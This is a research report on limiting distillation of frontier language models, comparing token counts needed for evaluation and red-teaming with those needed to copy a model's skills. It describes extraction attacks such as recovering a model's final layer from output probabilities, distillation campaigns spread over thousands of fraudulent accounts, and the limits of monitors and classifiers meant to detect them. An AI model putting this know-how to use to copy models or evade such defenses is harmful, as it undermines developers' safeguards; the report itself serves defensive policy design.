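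It is uncertain how much internal signals reduce the number of tokens needed to copy a leading model. They probably make each token more useful, though plainly not 5,000 times as useful. The earlier estimates for copying, such as 10 million tokens for a narrow skill that the student lacks, assume that the copier has only text. An operator who releases probabilities or activations should treat those estimates as too high.

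Probabilities can also reveal some of a model's weights. In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they had recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the company's ordinary programming interface for less than $20. The recovered layers were equivalent to the originals, though not identical number for number. They also found the exact width of a larger model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

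This result is more a warning about releasing probabilities than a way to steal a whole model. In a model with Kimi K3's dimensions, the final layer would hold about 1.1 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights, or 0.04 percent. The model's width is even easier to learn from an enclave that exports raw activations, because anyone can count the values in an activation vector.

Gradients need separate treatment. A gradient with respect to activations is the same size as the activations, but one with respect to the weights contains a number for every weight. For a trillion-parameter model, one weight gradient fills 2 terabytes at two bytes per number. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2019 that used access to gradients to reconstruct a small two-layer network almost exactly, but they explain that later methods based on it don't scale to production language models. The danger is therefore largely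 unproven for those models. Still, few research projects need to export weight gradients, so an operator would lose little by refusing to release them.

### Raw recordings and finished tools

Most interpretability tools are far smaller than the recorded activations used to build them. A basic probe has one number for each activation, plus one for its threshold. For a width of 10,000, the probe takes up about 20 kilobytes, the same as the activations for one token at one layer.

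An SAE is larger because it needs two sets of weights, one to turn activations into features and one to turn them back. With a width of 10,000 and 160,000 features:

- 2 × 10,000 × 160,000 = 3.2 billion numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes

That is still about 3,000 times smaller than a 20-terabyte recording, but a set of SAEs for a whole model is much larger. *Qwen-Scope* provides an SAE with about 80,000 features for each of Qwen3.5-27B's 64 layers. One full set contains about 54 billion numbers, twice as many as the model.

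Such a set is large but of limited use to a copier. Probes and SAEs work on the activations of the model they were made for, and a competitor who doesn't have that model can't produce those activations. A raw recording already pairs text with the teacher's internal response to it, which is a reason to treat the release of finished probes more leniently than that of raw recordings. Some remote systems return only the values a researcher requests.

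Finished natural language autoencoders are the important exception. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* started its autoencoder from Qwen3-8B, the model being studied, so the finished tool is a modified version of that model. If researchers built one the same way from a closed model, exporting it would release much of what the enclave exists to protect, even if they never exported an activation.

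### Ranges in tokens and bytes

These estimates assume one project on a model with a width of 10,000, a vocabulary of 160,000 and 100 layers, with each number stored in two bytes. They give the size of the raw recording if the researcher saves all of it.

| Project | Tokens processed | Recording sites | Raw recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for one concept | 100,000–100 million | 1–100 | 20 MB–200 GB |
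| Test of an existing SAE | 150,000–2.1 million | 1 | 3–42 GB |
| SAE for one layer | 5 million–16 billion | 1 | 100 GB–320 TB |
| SAEs for every layer | 5 million–8 billion | 100–300 | 10 TB–48 PB |
| Attribution graphs, with transcoders already built | 10,000–10 million | 100 | 20 GB–20 TB |
| Full next-token probabilities | 1 million–1 billion | final output | 320 GB–320 TB |

The SAE rows have the best support. Their low token counts come from Ghosh and colleagues, and their high counts come from Lieberum and colleagues. Some runs used fewer tokens, such as the 200,000 in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), but that study used a model with only 70 million parameters. For tests of existing SAEs, the low figure comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used up to 150,000 activations, and the high figure comes from Lieberum and colleagues, who used 2,048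 passages of 1,024 tokens.

The other rows are based on assumed project sizes. The probe estimates assume 1,000 to 100,000 labeled passages of 100 to 1,000 tokens, with activations saved for only one token in each. Saving activations for every token would make the recording 100 to 1,000 times larger without changing the number of tokens processed. A request for interpretability access should therefore specify which tokens' activations will be saved, at which sites and at what precision. Most of these projects could be done without the model writing any tokens.

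## Testing whether one cap can separate research from copying

For a single output cap to allow research and prevent copying, it has to be at least as large as the biggest project the operator will approve. It also has to be smaller than the least output that would transfer the ability the developer wants to protect:

- largest approved research need ≤ cap < smallest output that transfers the ability

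If research needs at least as many outputs as copying does, no cap works, and the operator must either turn away some research or accept some copying. Whether a cap works therefore depends on which projects the operator approves and which ability the developer protects.

### The ranges side by side

The table lists the earlier estimates for one project on one model. Sizes assume four bytes per token, except in the interpretability row, which gives the size of raw recordings.

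| Work | Output tokens | Distinct prompts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | | | |
| Question-and-answer test | 120,000–210 million | 200–1,000 | 480 KB–840 MB |
| Agent evaluation | 3.75 million–1 billion | 50–100 | 15 MB–4 GB |
| Broad index of nine evaluations | 73–275 million | 5,156 | 290 MB–1.1 GB |
| Human red-teaming | 2.7–246 million | up to 9,000–82,000 | 11–980 MB |
| Automated attacks | 1.4–300 million | up to 4,700–100,000 | 6 MB–1.2 GB |
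| Automated audit | 1.5–600 million | 100–500 scenarios | 6 MB–2.4 GB |
| Preference data, full answers | 600,000–640 million | 1,000–64,000 | 2.4 MB–2.6 GB |
| Preference data, bare grades | 1,000–1 million | 1,000–256,000 answers to grade | 4 KB–4 MB |
| Interpretability recordings | often none | existing text | 20 MB–48 PB |
| **Copying** | | | |
| Narrow skill the student already has | 60,000–7 million | 100–1,000 | 240 KB–28 MB |
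| Narrow skill the student lacks | 600,000–70 million | 1,000–10,000 | 2.4–280 MB |
| Broad reasoning style | 2.5 million–5.6 billion | 1,000–800,000 | 10 MB–22 GB |
| Wholesale copy | 2.5 billion–3.8 trillion | 1–150 million | 10 GB–15 TB |

Wholesale copying is the only kind of copying that needs more tokens than every research project in the table. The margin is small, since a large agent evaluation could produce 1 billion tokens and the low estimate for a wholesale copy is 2.5 billion. The token counts for the other kinds of copying overlap with those for nearly all the research. Training on bare grades takes far fewer tokens than the copying rows show, because those rows assume that the copier collects full answers. A low token count therefore does not clearly separate research that collects only grades from copying.

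A cap on distinct prompts works better for some projects. An agent evaluation with 100 tasks and an audit with 500 scenarios both stay below the 1,000 examples at which a student model starts to learn a new skill. But the broad index has 5,156 tasks, and red-teamers may write tens of thousands of attacks. Counting prompts also understates the training data in long agent rollouts, since each rollout can supply several examples.

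A byte cap no longer separates research from copying once the operator approves large interpretability exports. The smallest recording in the earlier estimates for training a sparse autoencoder was 100 gigabytes, and a cap high enough to allow it would also allow 25 billion tokens of plain text.

### A cap against copying a narrow skill

Suppose the operator wants to allow one run of the Artificial Analysis index on Claude Fable 5.2, and the developer wants to protect a skill that a competitor's model could learn from 1,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each.

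- Research need: 275 million tokens
- Copying need: 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million tokens
- Research need ÷ copying need: about 27

The cap would have to be at least 275 million tokens to allow the benchmark run and less than 10 million to stop the copier, which is impossible. The assumed trace length already favors the cap, because longer traces increase the amount a copier has to collect. At 2,500 tokens per trace, the average in *Compress-Distill*, the benchmark run would be 110 times as large as the copier's training set. Even with the highest estimate of the number of traces, for a skill the student lacks, the copier would need only 70 million tokens, about a quarter of the benchmark run.

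If the operator set the cap just under 10 million tokens anyway, an evaluator could run about 227 rollouts at the average length in the Fable 5.2 run. Using them all on a single test would give a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. For long agent tasks that use 500,000 output tokens per rollout, the evaluator could run only 20 rollouts, and the margin would be about 22 points.

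If the operator approves only very small studies, a cap can keep a student model from learning a narrow skill it lacks, but it may not prevent copying that brings out a skill the student already has. A single pass through 200 short questions produces about 120,000 tokens. That is well under the 600,000 at which a student might start to learn a new skill, but twice the 60,000 that may be enough to bring out an existing one.

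### A cap against copying a whole model

The comparison is different when the developer is worried about a copy of the whole model. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is 151 billion tokens, or about 550 times the Fable 5.2 run. The table makes the same comparison for other campaigns. The figure of 28.8 million exchanges comes from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. It covers some of the same dates as the larger Alibaba count, so the two may include some of the same exchanges.

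| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Multiple of the 275-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 150 million | 0.5 |
| Moonshot AI, reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 12 |
| MiniMax, reported February 2026 | 13 million | 13 billion | 47 |
| Alibaba, April 22–June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 105 |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion | 549 |

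A cap of 1 billion tokens would allow every research project in the first table and stop all of these campaigns except DeepSeek's. At 9,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's campaign would come to 1.35 billion tokens, so it may have been larger than the table suggests. It was also narrower. Anthropic found that it concentrated on reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions.

These campaigns make the cap look safer than it is, because the companies may have taken much more than they needed. A 1-billion-token cap is still below the low estimate of 2.5 billion tokens for a wholesale copy, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 151. That estimate is more of a guess than the campaign sizes are, so an operator should treat the result only as encouraging.

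The operator also has to apply the cap to a project or an institution rather than to each account. Anthropic counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in the larger Alibaba campaign, according to ThePrint, an average of at most about 43 million tokens per account. That is less than a sixth of one legitimate benchmark run, so a cap on each account would have stopped evaluators before it stopped the average account in the campaign. An enclave operator can avoid this problem because it knows who its researchers are.

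### Objections to the comparison

One could object that most benchmark answers would make poor training data, because evaluators choose the questions to measure a model. Interconnects' newsletter essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* partly supports this, describing the gains from distillation as uneven, with a little data in the right area sometimes producing a very large improvement. Most of the benchmark index would be in the wrong area for any particular copier. For example, only 198 of the index's 5,156 tasks involve software projects or general command-line work. If the 594 rollouts on those tasks averaged 110,000 tokens, they would total about 65 million.

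This objection is right about honest evaluators, but a cap does not control what a researcher asks. Anyone allowed to generate 275 million tokens could request 27,500 reasoning traces on a single subject, so the operator has to judge a cap by the most harmful use of the allowance. The low training value of benchmark answers is a good reason to control which prompts researchers run, but it doesn't make a large general allowance any safer.

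Repeated attempts also add little new material for a student model, so counting them may overstate the danger of research. Excluding them changes little for the index, where 5,156 of the 6,252 rollouts are first attempts at a task, but much more for agent evaluations. The largest agent evaluation in the table runs 100 tasks ten times in each of two settings, so 95 percent of its rollouts are repeats. Counting one rollout per task reduces its output from 1 billion tokens to 50 million. That is still five times the copier's 10 million, but counting this way could let the operator approve a smaller evaluation that the full count would have ruled out.

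Caps on individual projects look weaker when their outputs can be combined. Ten runs of the index would produce 2.75 billion tokens, more than the low estimate for a wholesale copy, even though each run fits easily under a 1-billion-token cap. The combined total matters if researchers pool their allowances or if one thief gains access to all their files. An operator with many projects therefore also needs a limit on the whole program. That limit is harder to set because each new project adds to the tokens needed for research but not to the number needed for a copy.

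A daily limit does not solve the problem for narrow skills. At 1 million tokens a day, the Fable 5.2 run would take 275 days, while a copier could collect 10 million tokens in ten days. If the operator raised the limit to 55 million a day so that an evaluator could finish within five days, the copier would need less than five hours.

Delay is more useful against wholesale copying. At 55 million tokens a day, collecting 2.5 billion tokens would take about 45 days, and collecting 151 billion would take seven and a half years, by which time the model would be long out of date. A rate limit gives the operator time to notice a large collection before it's complete, but it can't replace a cap.

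### What a cap can still do

The best argument for a cap is that it limits how much a developer can lose through one project. A cap of 300 million tokens allows the Fable 5.2 run with a small margin. If the researcher were dishonest, or someone stole the researcher's login, the loss could not exceed 300 million tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the estimated output of the larger Alibaba campaign. That campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A thief working at that rate would reach the cap in under three hours, but without a cap could pass the low estimate for a wholesale copy within a day.

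A cap can also reduce a copier's gain without preventing copying altogether. In Khilar's extraction experiment, a cap of 3,000 examples would have left the student model with about a third less improvement than it got from 10,000.

Anyone collecting more than the cap allows would need another approved project, with another research plan and more people who could be held responsible. That requirement is a stronger deterrent than the price of the output, since the 10 million tokens in the narrow-skill example would cost only $200 from Claude Opus 5.5.

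Caps have practical advantages too. The operator doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions, and researchers can plan around a limit they know in advance. Metering usage also reveals mistakes, such as a faulty program that keeps sending requests overnight.

A cap that works today may stop working as models change. If the output of the largest agent evaluation grew fourfold, it would reach 4 billion tokens and exceed the low estimate for a wholesale copy. Fourfold is roughly the difference between Fable 5.2 and the median model on the index. Better open models may also reduce the number of tokens needed to make a copy, so the operator should repeat the test for every new model.

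A cap is therefore useful for limiting total losses, but it is a poor way to protect a narrow skill. A developer who uses a cap for that purpose will probably set a limit that blocks serious evaluations and still allows the skill to be copied.

### Whether query content can replace counting

A provider could instead examine what researchers ask, and intervene only when their queries look like an attempt to copy the model. Khilar tested this idea on about a million messages sent to a public chatbot between April 2023 and April 2024. Khilar assumed that a provider had only the text of the queries and could not link accounts through payment details or network addresses.

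Khilar's main monitor analyzes traffic one week at a time. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its topic, compares each account's queries with traffic from the previous four weeks, and searches for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted together. It raises an alarm if that group stands out more than almost any group of ordinary users did in earlier weeks.

To test the monitor, Khilar added simulated copying campaigns to the real traffic. Each used 50 accounts to send about 1,640 queries a week from a mathematics dataset. The monitor caught between 79 and 93 percent of the campaigns, depending on the run, and raised false alarms in 0.7 percent of ordinary weeks. Khilar then replaced the campaign with a harmless user running the GSM8K mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts. The monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as for copying.

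Khilar had designed the monitor while looking at those weeks, so a fairer test used 17 later weeks that were not used in the design. The table shows the percentage of these later weeks in which each of four monitors raised an alarm.

| What the monitor looks for | Ordinary traffic | Copying campaign | Benchmark run from 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group concentrated on one topic (main monitor) | 1.8 | 86 | 87 |
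| Accounts whose topics shift together | 1.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Several such groups at once | 1.9 | 97 | 97 |
| Unusual numbers of queries on a topic | 1.5 | 61 | 46 |

The first three monitors separated copying from ordinary chat very well, but they were as likely to flag a benchmark run as a copying campaign, so an alarm did not help a reviewer tell which of the two had caused it. The fourth did slightly better, but it missed 39 percent of the copying campaigns and flagged almost half of the benchmark runs.

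These monitors respond when a group of accounts suddenly asks about the same narrow subject. Evaluators and copiers both do this because they want to cover one ability thoroughly. Khilar had expected the main monitor to detect the artificial style of machine-generated questions, but it caught campaigns with human-written questions more often than those with generated ones (94 percent against 79 percent).

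A better monitor could not fully overcome this problem if the two kinds of traffic were truly identical. Khilar gives a limit for that case:

- highest possible detection rate = α ÷ π

Here α is the share of weeks without copying in which the provider will tolerate a false alarm, and π is the share of those weeks in which a harmless group sends the same kind of queries as a copier. If α is 1 percent and π is 20 percent, the monitor can catch at most 5 percent of copying campaigns. Researchers in a busy enclave may run a benchmark every week, which would raise π to 100 percent and make the detection rate no higher than the false-alarm rate.

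Real evaluations and real copying probably differ, so this limit is a worst case. Khilar's data also came from a consumer chatbot, where benchmark runs are rare, and the harmless runs all used one school mathematics test. A monitor with examples of many evaluations might learn to tell some of them from copying, but not when a copier sends the same public benchmark questions.

### What Anthropic reported in October 2026

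Anthropic reported much better results from its own defenses. The company claims that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of Claude's reasoning tokens than before, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

Anthropic concentrated on reasoning because it is especially valuable for training. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), the company trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Protecting the full traces therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points, but the summaries still produced a capable model.

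许 describes three layers of defense:

- **Restricted reasoning.** Claude's reasoning reaches commercial users in encrypted form, and new limits govern how they can reuse it in later requests.
- **A two-stage classifier.** This program looks for requests that try to recover the protected reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 percent.
- **Penalties for repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests.

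Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts as well, some of them within two hours of the start of an attack.

The size of the reduction is still uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that Anthropic used its own estimates and that nobody has independently measured the result. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the full set of defenses, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

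Even a 99 percent reduction can leave enough output to copy a narrow skill. If all 151 billion tokens estimated for the larger Alibaba campaign had been reasoning, a 90 percent cut would leave about 15 billion and a 99 percent cut would leave about 1.5 billion. That 1.5 billion is below the low estimate for a wholesale copy but 150 times the 10 million tokens in the narrow-skill example.

### What the defenses cost legitimate users

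The restrictions on reasoning affect honest developers. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that a developer who continues a conversation must send back Claude's encrypted reasoning along with the earlier messages, instructions and tools. If any of these have changed, the request fails. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026.

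Evaluators are likely to run into this rule because the software around an agent often shortens the history during a long task. Anthropic offers its own way to shorten the history, and developers can also drop the affected reasoning and continue. Anthropic warns that dropping it can significantly increase output tokens. An evaluator with a token cap would then reach it sooner, and the missing reasoning might also change how the model behaves.

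Four recent Claude models can use saved reasoning only when the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account. This protects private information in shared transcripts, but it makes replication harder, because a laboratory that receives a partly finished rollout from another has to continue it without the earlier reasoning.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent adds up over a long task. If the classifier checked every request separately and wrongly blocked one in a thousand, an agent would have a 5 percent chance of at least one false block in 50 steps and a 39 percent chance in 500. The true rate is lower than 0.1 percent, and an evaluator can usually retry, so these figures are upper estimates for typical requests. They may be too low for researchers who study reasoning, because their questions are more likely to resemble attempts to extract it.

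Some users also lose their accounts by mistake. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and granted about 1,700, or 3 percent. It does not give a separate figure for distillation.

Anthropic reports that it gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. This makes the defenses more credible, since a company has little commercial reason to turn away that much business, but it doesn't confirm the size of the reduction.

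### Why the two results do not conflict

Khilar's false alarms on benchmark runs and Anthropic's false-positive rate have different denominators. Khilar took the weeks that contained a benchmark run and counted how many set off the monitor. Anthropic's rate covers all legitimate traffic, of which evaluations are presumably a tiny part. If evaluators sent one in every 10,000 requests, a classifier could block all of their requests and still have a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent. The published rate therefore can't show how often Anthropic's defenses interrupt evaluators.

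Khilar's monitor also has a harder task than Anthropic's classifier, because it has to infer copying from the topics of otherwise ordinary questions. The classifier looks for attempts to obtain reasoning that Anthropic has chosen to withhold, and few customers have a legitimate reason to try. That distinction would be of little use in an enclave where researchers have permission to read the full traces.

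Khilar and Anthropic also measured success differently. Khilar planted the campaigns and so knew exactly how many the monitor missed. Anthropic measured how much reasoning the distillers it had identified were still getting, but it can't count what undetected ones took. Anthropic's result is good evidence that a provider can make bulk extraction of hidden reasoning much harder, but it doesn't show that a provider can tell a copier from an evaluator when both ask permitted questions and receive permitted answers.

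Anthropic's use of tighter limits for accounts that keep trying is a useful model for considering what queries contain as well as how many there are. An enclave operator could start with a cap large enough for the approved research and reduce it only if a researcher's queries departed from the agreed work without a good explanation. Khilar recommends that a person review each alarm before the provider acts. This review is easier in an enclave than on a commercial service because the operator can ask the researcher what the queries were for.

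## Setting a separate budget for each research purpose

A single cap can't protect a narrow skill from distillation, because a researcher can use the whole allowance on one subject. A per-purpose budget ties the allowance to one declared task. For example, an evaluator with permission to run 1,000 agreed questions ten times can generate a lot of output, but only on those questions. The budget's units have to differ between tasks because the work differs. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, a study of what outside researchers ask for, found that the access they need varies greatly with their research area.

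### From a protocol to a budget

The researcher first declares a protocol, which states the question, the tasks, the model version, the number of repeats, the settings and who has to read the reasoning. The operator keeps a copy of the task file, which a simple program can later compare with the prompts that reached the model.

The operator then chooses the units. Each purpose needs limits in at least two units, because a single limit is easy to get around. A researcher limited only by the number of prompts could pack twenty problems into each one, and a researcher limited only by the number of grades could ask for a long explanation with each.

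| Purpose | Main unit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | distinct tasks × repeats | visible reasoning tokens |
| Red-teaming | attempts per forbidden behavior | full transcripts of successful attacks |
| Preference data | distinct prompts × answers | visible tokens |
| Model as judge | grades | tokens per grade |
| Interpretability | bytes of activations saved | tokens processed |

These units cover the same things as the query budget, data budget and interface that Libon and colleagues use to describe a copier. Le and colleagues prefer to count queries rather than tokens, partly because a query count is the same for every model, while a token count depends on how the model splits text and how long its replies are. That makes queries easier to plan with, but an operator who counted only queries could not control length.

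The next step is to work out how large a sample the question needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it comes to:

- questions = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²ₐ ÷ *K*ₐ + σ²ᵦ ÷ *K*ᵦ) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's score varies randomly between attempts at the same question, and *K* is the number of attempts per question. If the σ² terms are zero and ω² is 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions. With random variation included and 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable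 difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

The same assumptions give these figures for 1,000 tasks, with each attempt taking 10,000 output tokens:

| Attempts per task | Smallest detectable difference | Output tokens per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 10 million |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 30 million |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 100 million |

An operator can use such a table to check whether the question needs ten attempts. An evaluator who only has to detect a 5-point change could need just three. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems that write software, likewise replaces rules such as "always run the benchmark 100 times" with an explicit trade-off between precision and cost.

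Repeats may help even less than the table suggests. Miller's example assumes that success rates are spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100 percent, which makes results vary a lot between attempts. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80 percent of the problems. Unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. By their formula, three attempts would narrow the median model's interval by about 9 percent and ten by about 12 percent.

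Zhou and colleagues tested single programming answers at a low randomness setting, so agents may well vary more. They also studied how well a score carries over to new problems, but repeats help much more when an evaluator cares only about these particular 1,000 tasks or is looking for rare behavior. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs, enough to estimate roughly what further runs would add. An operator could approve the pilot immediately and decide on the remaining repeats after seeing the results.

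As the work proceeds, the operator logs each unit separately and lets the researcher see the balance. A researcher who needs more applies for an increase and gives a reason, such as attempts that ran longer than in the pilot or an unexpected behavior that needs checking. The operator must then consider whether the reason supports the amount and how much output on the same skill other projects have already received.

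### A budget for 1,000 tasks and ten repeats

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model version programs better than the last one. Each attempt takes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of answer, as in the earlier example.

- 1,000 tasks × 10 attempts × 10,000 tokens = 100 million output tokens

The model writes 100 million tokens in every row of the next table, so a cap on generated tokens applies equally to all of them. The rows differ in how many tasks the evaluator runs and how much of the output a person can read.

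| Tasks × attempts | What the evaluator reads | Visible tokens | Full reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | everything | 100 million | 10,000, on 10,000 tasks |
| 1,000 × 10 | everything | 100 million | 10,000, on 1,000 tasks |
| 100 × 100 | everything | 100 million | 10,000, on 100 tasks |
| 1,000 × 10 | all answers, reasoning for one attempt per task | 28 million | 1,000, on 1,000 tasks |
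| 1,000 × 10 | all scores, 200 complete transcripts | 2 million | 200, on up to 200 tasks |

The best evidence suggests that the training value may hardly fall over the first three rows, even though the number of distinct tasks drops. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems, kept the correct ones and trained four student models on them. Students trained on 500 problems with 128 attempts each did about as well as students trained on 16,000 problems with four attempts each.

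Yu and colleagues think the students mainly learned habits, such as breaking a problem into steps, rather than facts. In support of this explanation, students trained only on solutions with incorrect answers improved about 95 percent as much as those trained on correct solutions. An operator should therefore not assume that repeated or failed attempts are useless to a copier.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives some support to a limit on distinct prompts. The researchers trained a student on seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples and estimated how much it gained from more distinct prompts and from more answers per prompt. Adding distinct prompts had nearly twice the effect (4.8 against 2.6 on a standardized scale). But the estimate comes from only seven data points, and in several of the datasets both quantities increased together. The last dataset added answers while keeping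 the number of prompts about the same, and the student's score on a mathematics contest still rose from 41.3 to 49.3 percent.

Yu and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to a fixed budget because they held the number of attempts constant. However, it mostly concerns student models that could already do the mathematics, so it is evidence about eliciting existing skills. Prompt variety probably matters more when the student model lacks the skill. A limit on distinct prompts is still worth having, but it offers less protection than it appears to.

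Hiding reasoning usually has a larger effect. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student model scored 44.2 percent on the MATH benchmark after training on full reasoning and 10.4 percent after training on final answers alone. A 3-billion-parameter student from another model family scored 15.4 and 6.8 percent, respectively.

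Those answers contained little besides the result. A programming answer contains the whole program, and Jiang's student did no worse at programming without the worked steps. Web agents fall in between. Their actions are visible, and in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* the student kept most of its success without the reasoning. It did worse when its teacher had a larger allowance for thinking (24.4 percent against 41.5), because the longer thinking did not appear in the visible text.

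A copier can also try to rebuild the reasoning that the operator hides. *TraceForge* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model wrote plausible reasoning to fit known questions and answers. Student models trained on this invented reasoning could do better than those trained on answers alone, although the results for programming were weaker.

For the programming evaluation, the limits in the fourth row may protect less than the 1,000 traces suggest, because all 10,000 programs are still readable. The limits in the last row are much safer, though the 200 full transcripts they allow may be enough to bring out a skill that a student model already has. They also make it easier for the evaluator to miss rare cheating. If the model cheats in 1 percent of attempts, a random sample of 200 transcripts has a 13 percent chance of containing no cheating.

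### What existing programs do

The closest working precedent comes from social media research. Meta lets approved researchers search public posts through its Content Library, either on a website or with their own programs. Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting* sets these limits for each researcher:

| What Meta counts | Limit |
|---|---|
| Search queries | 60 a minute |
| Large searches that run in the background | 1 a minute, up to 100,000 results each |
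| Records retrieved, such as posts | 500,000 in any seven days |
| Comments retrieved | 500,000 in any seven days |
| Queries with images or video, in outside clean rooms that support them | 1,000 in any seven days |

Researchers can check their balance at any time, estimate how many results a search would return before running it, and ask the support team for an increase. The system also reserves part of the budget for searches still in progress. An enclave operator could copy that feature so that an evaluation doesn't run out of tokens halfway through a task.

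Meta uses different units for different material, but the budgets don't depend on the purpose of the research. They also renew, so one researcher could retrieve 26 million posts and other records in a year, and ten colleagues could retrieve 260 million. Renewable budgets suit Meta's stated aims of keeping the service fast and preventing flooding, but they would be a poor way to prevent copying.

AI companies' programs for outside researchers mostly set their limits in money. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes an offer of $1,000 in credits for work on AI safety and alignment, with more in rare cases. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. A research program with many members should apply through a single account, and can apply again if its needs change. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits through its Researcher Access Program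 and reviews applications four times a year. Its credits expire after 12 months and cannot be extended or renewed.

At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, the $1,000 grant buys 50 million output tokens, ignoring input costs. That is five times the 10 million tokens in the narrow-skill example, but it would have covered only about a ninth of the cost of the Artificial Analysis run on the same model. Like a single cap, the grant is too small for a serious evaluation but still large enough to allow copying. However, it was not meant as a security limit, and researchers can buy more credits.

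Purpose does affect who gets access and how a model answers them. OpenAI's applicants choose from a list of research areas. In its *Life science research special access program*, OpenAI considers the intended use and the institution's security before letting models give more detailed answers on sensitive biology. Anthropic's program does not exempt red-teamers from its usage policy. Those who work closely with an Anthropic employee can get an exemption through internal approval, and others can apply to the company's bug bounty program.

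According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), OpenAI's largest academic offer is for researchers in mathematics and the sciences rather than people who study AI itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* explains that each award sets the type of account and the level of use.

The published terms of these programs contain no output allowance based on a research protocol. One likely reason is the number of applicants. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and can't explain each rejection individually. Setting a budget for each purpose takes more work per applicant, so it suits an enclave with dozens of projects better than an open program.

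Slow reviews are also a problem. Some of the evaluations Charnock and colleagues studied lasted less than a week, so an evaluator who had to wait for the next monthly review might miss the model's release. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends fast-track appeals for researchers and an access program run by an independent intermediary. An intermediary would also help with budgets, because a developer has an interest in refusing more output to an evaluator who has just found something embarrassing.

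### Charging for information instead of tokens

Any count of prompts or tokens treats a dull output and a revealing one alike. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed charging each query by how much it reveals. The user pays in computing time, by solving a puzzle before the server releases the answer. The method has five steps:

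1. The owner trains 50 to 250 auxiliary models on its own data. When a query arrives, these models vote on the answer. A near-unanimous vote means that the answer reveals little, and a split vote means that it reveals more.
2. The server adds this cost to the user's running total and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. It converts the difference into a puzzle, whose expected solving time grows exponentially with the difference.
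4. The user's computer searches for a piece of text whose digital fingerprint begins with *k* zeros. This takes 2^*k* tries on average, but the server can check the result in one.
5. The server releases the original answer, unaltered.

The cost in the first step comes from differential privacy, a branch of mathematics for measuring how much an answer reveals about the data behind it. Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on models that classify small images. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories.

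| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Copier with photographs from another set | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 23,921 seconds | 64.0% |
| Copier with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Copier with relevant photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

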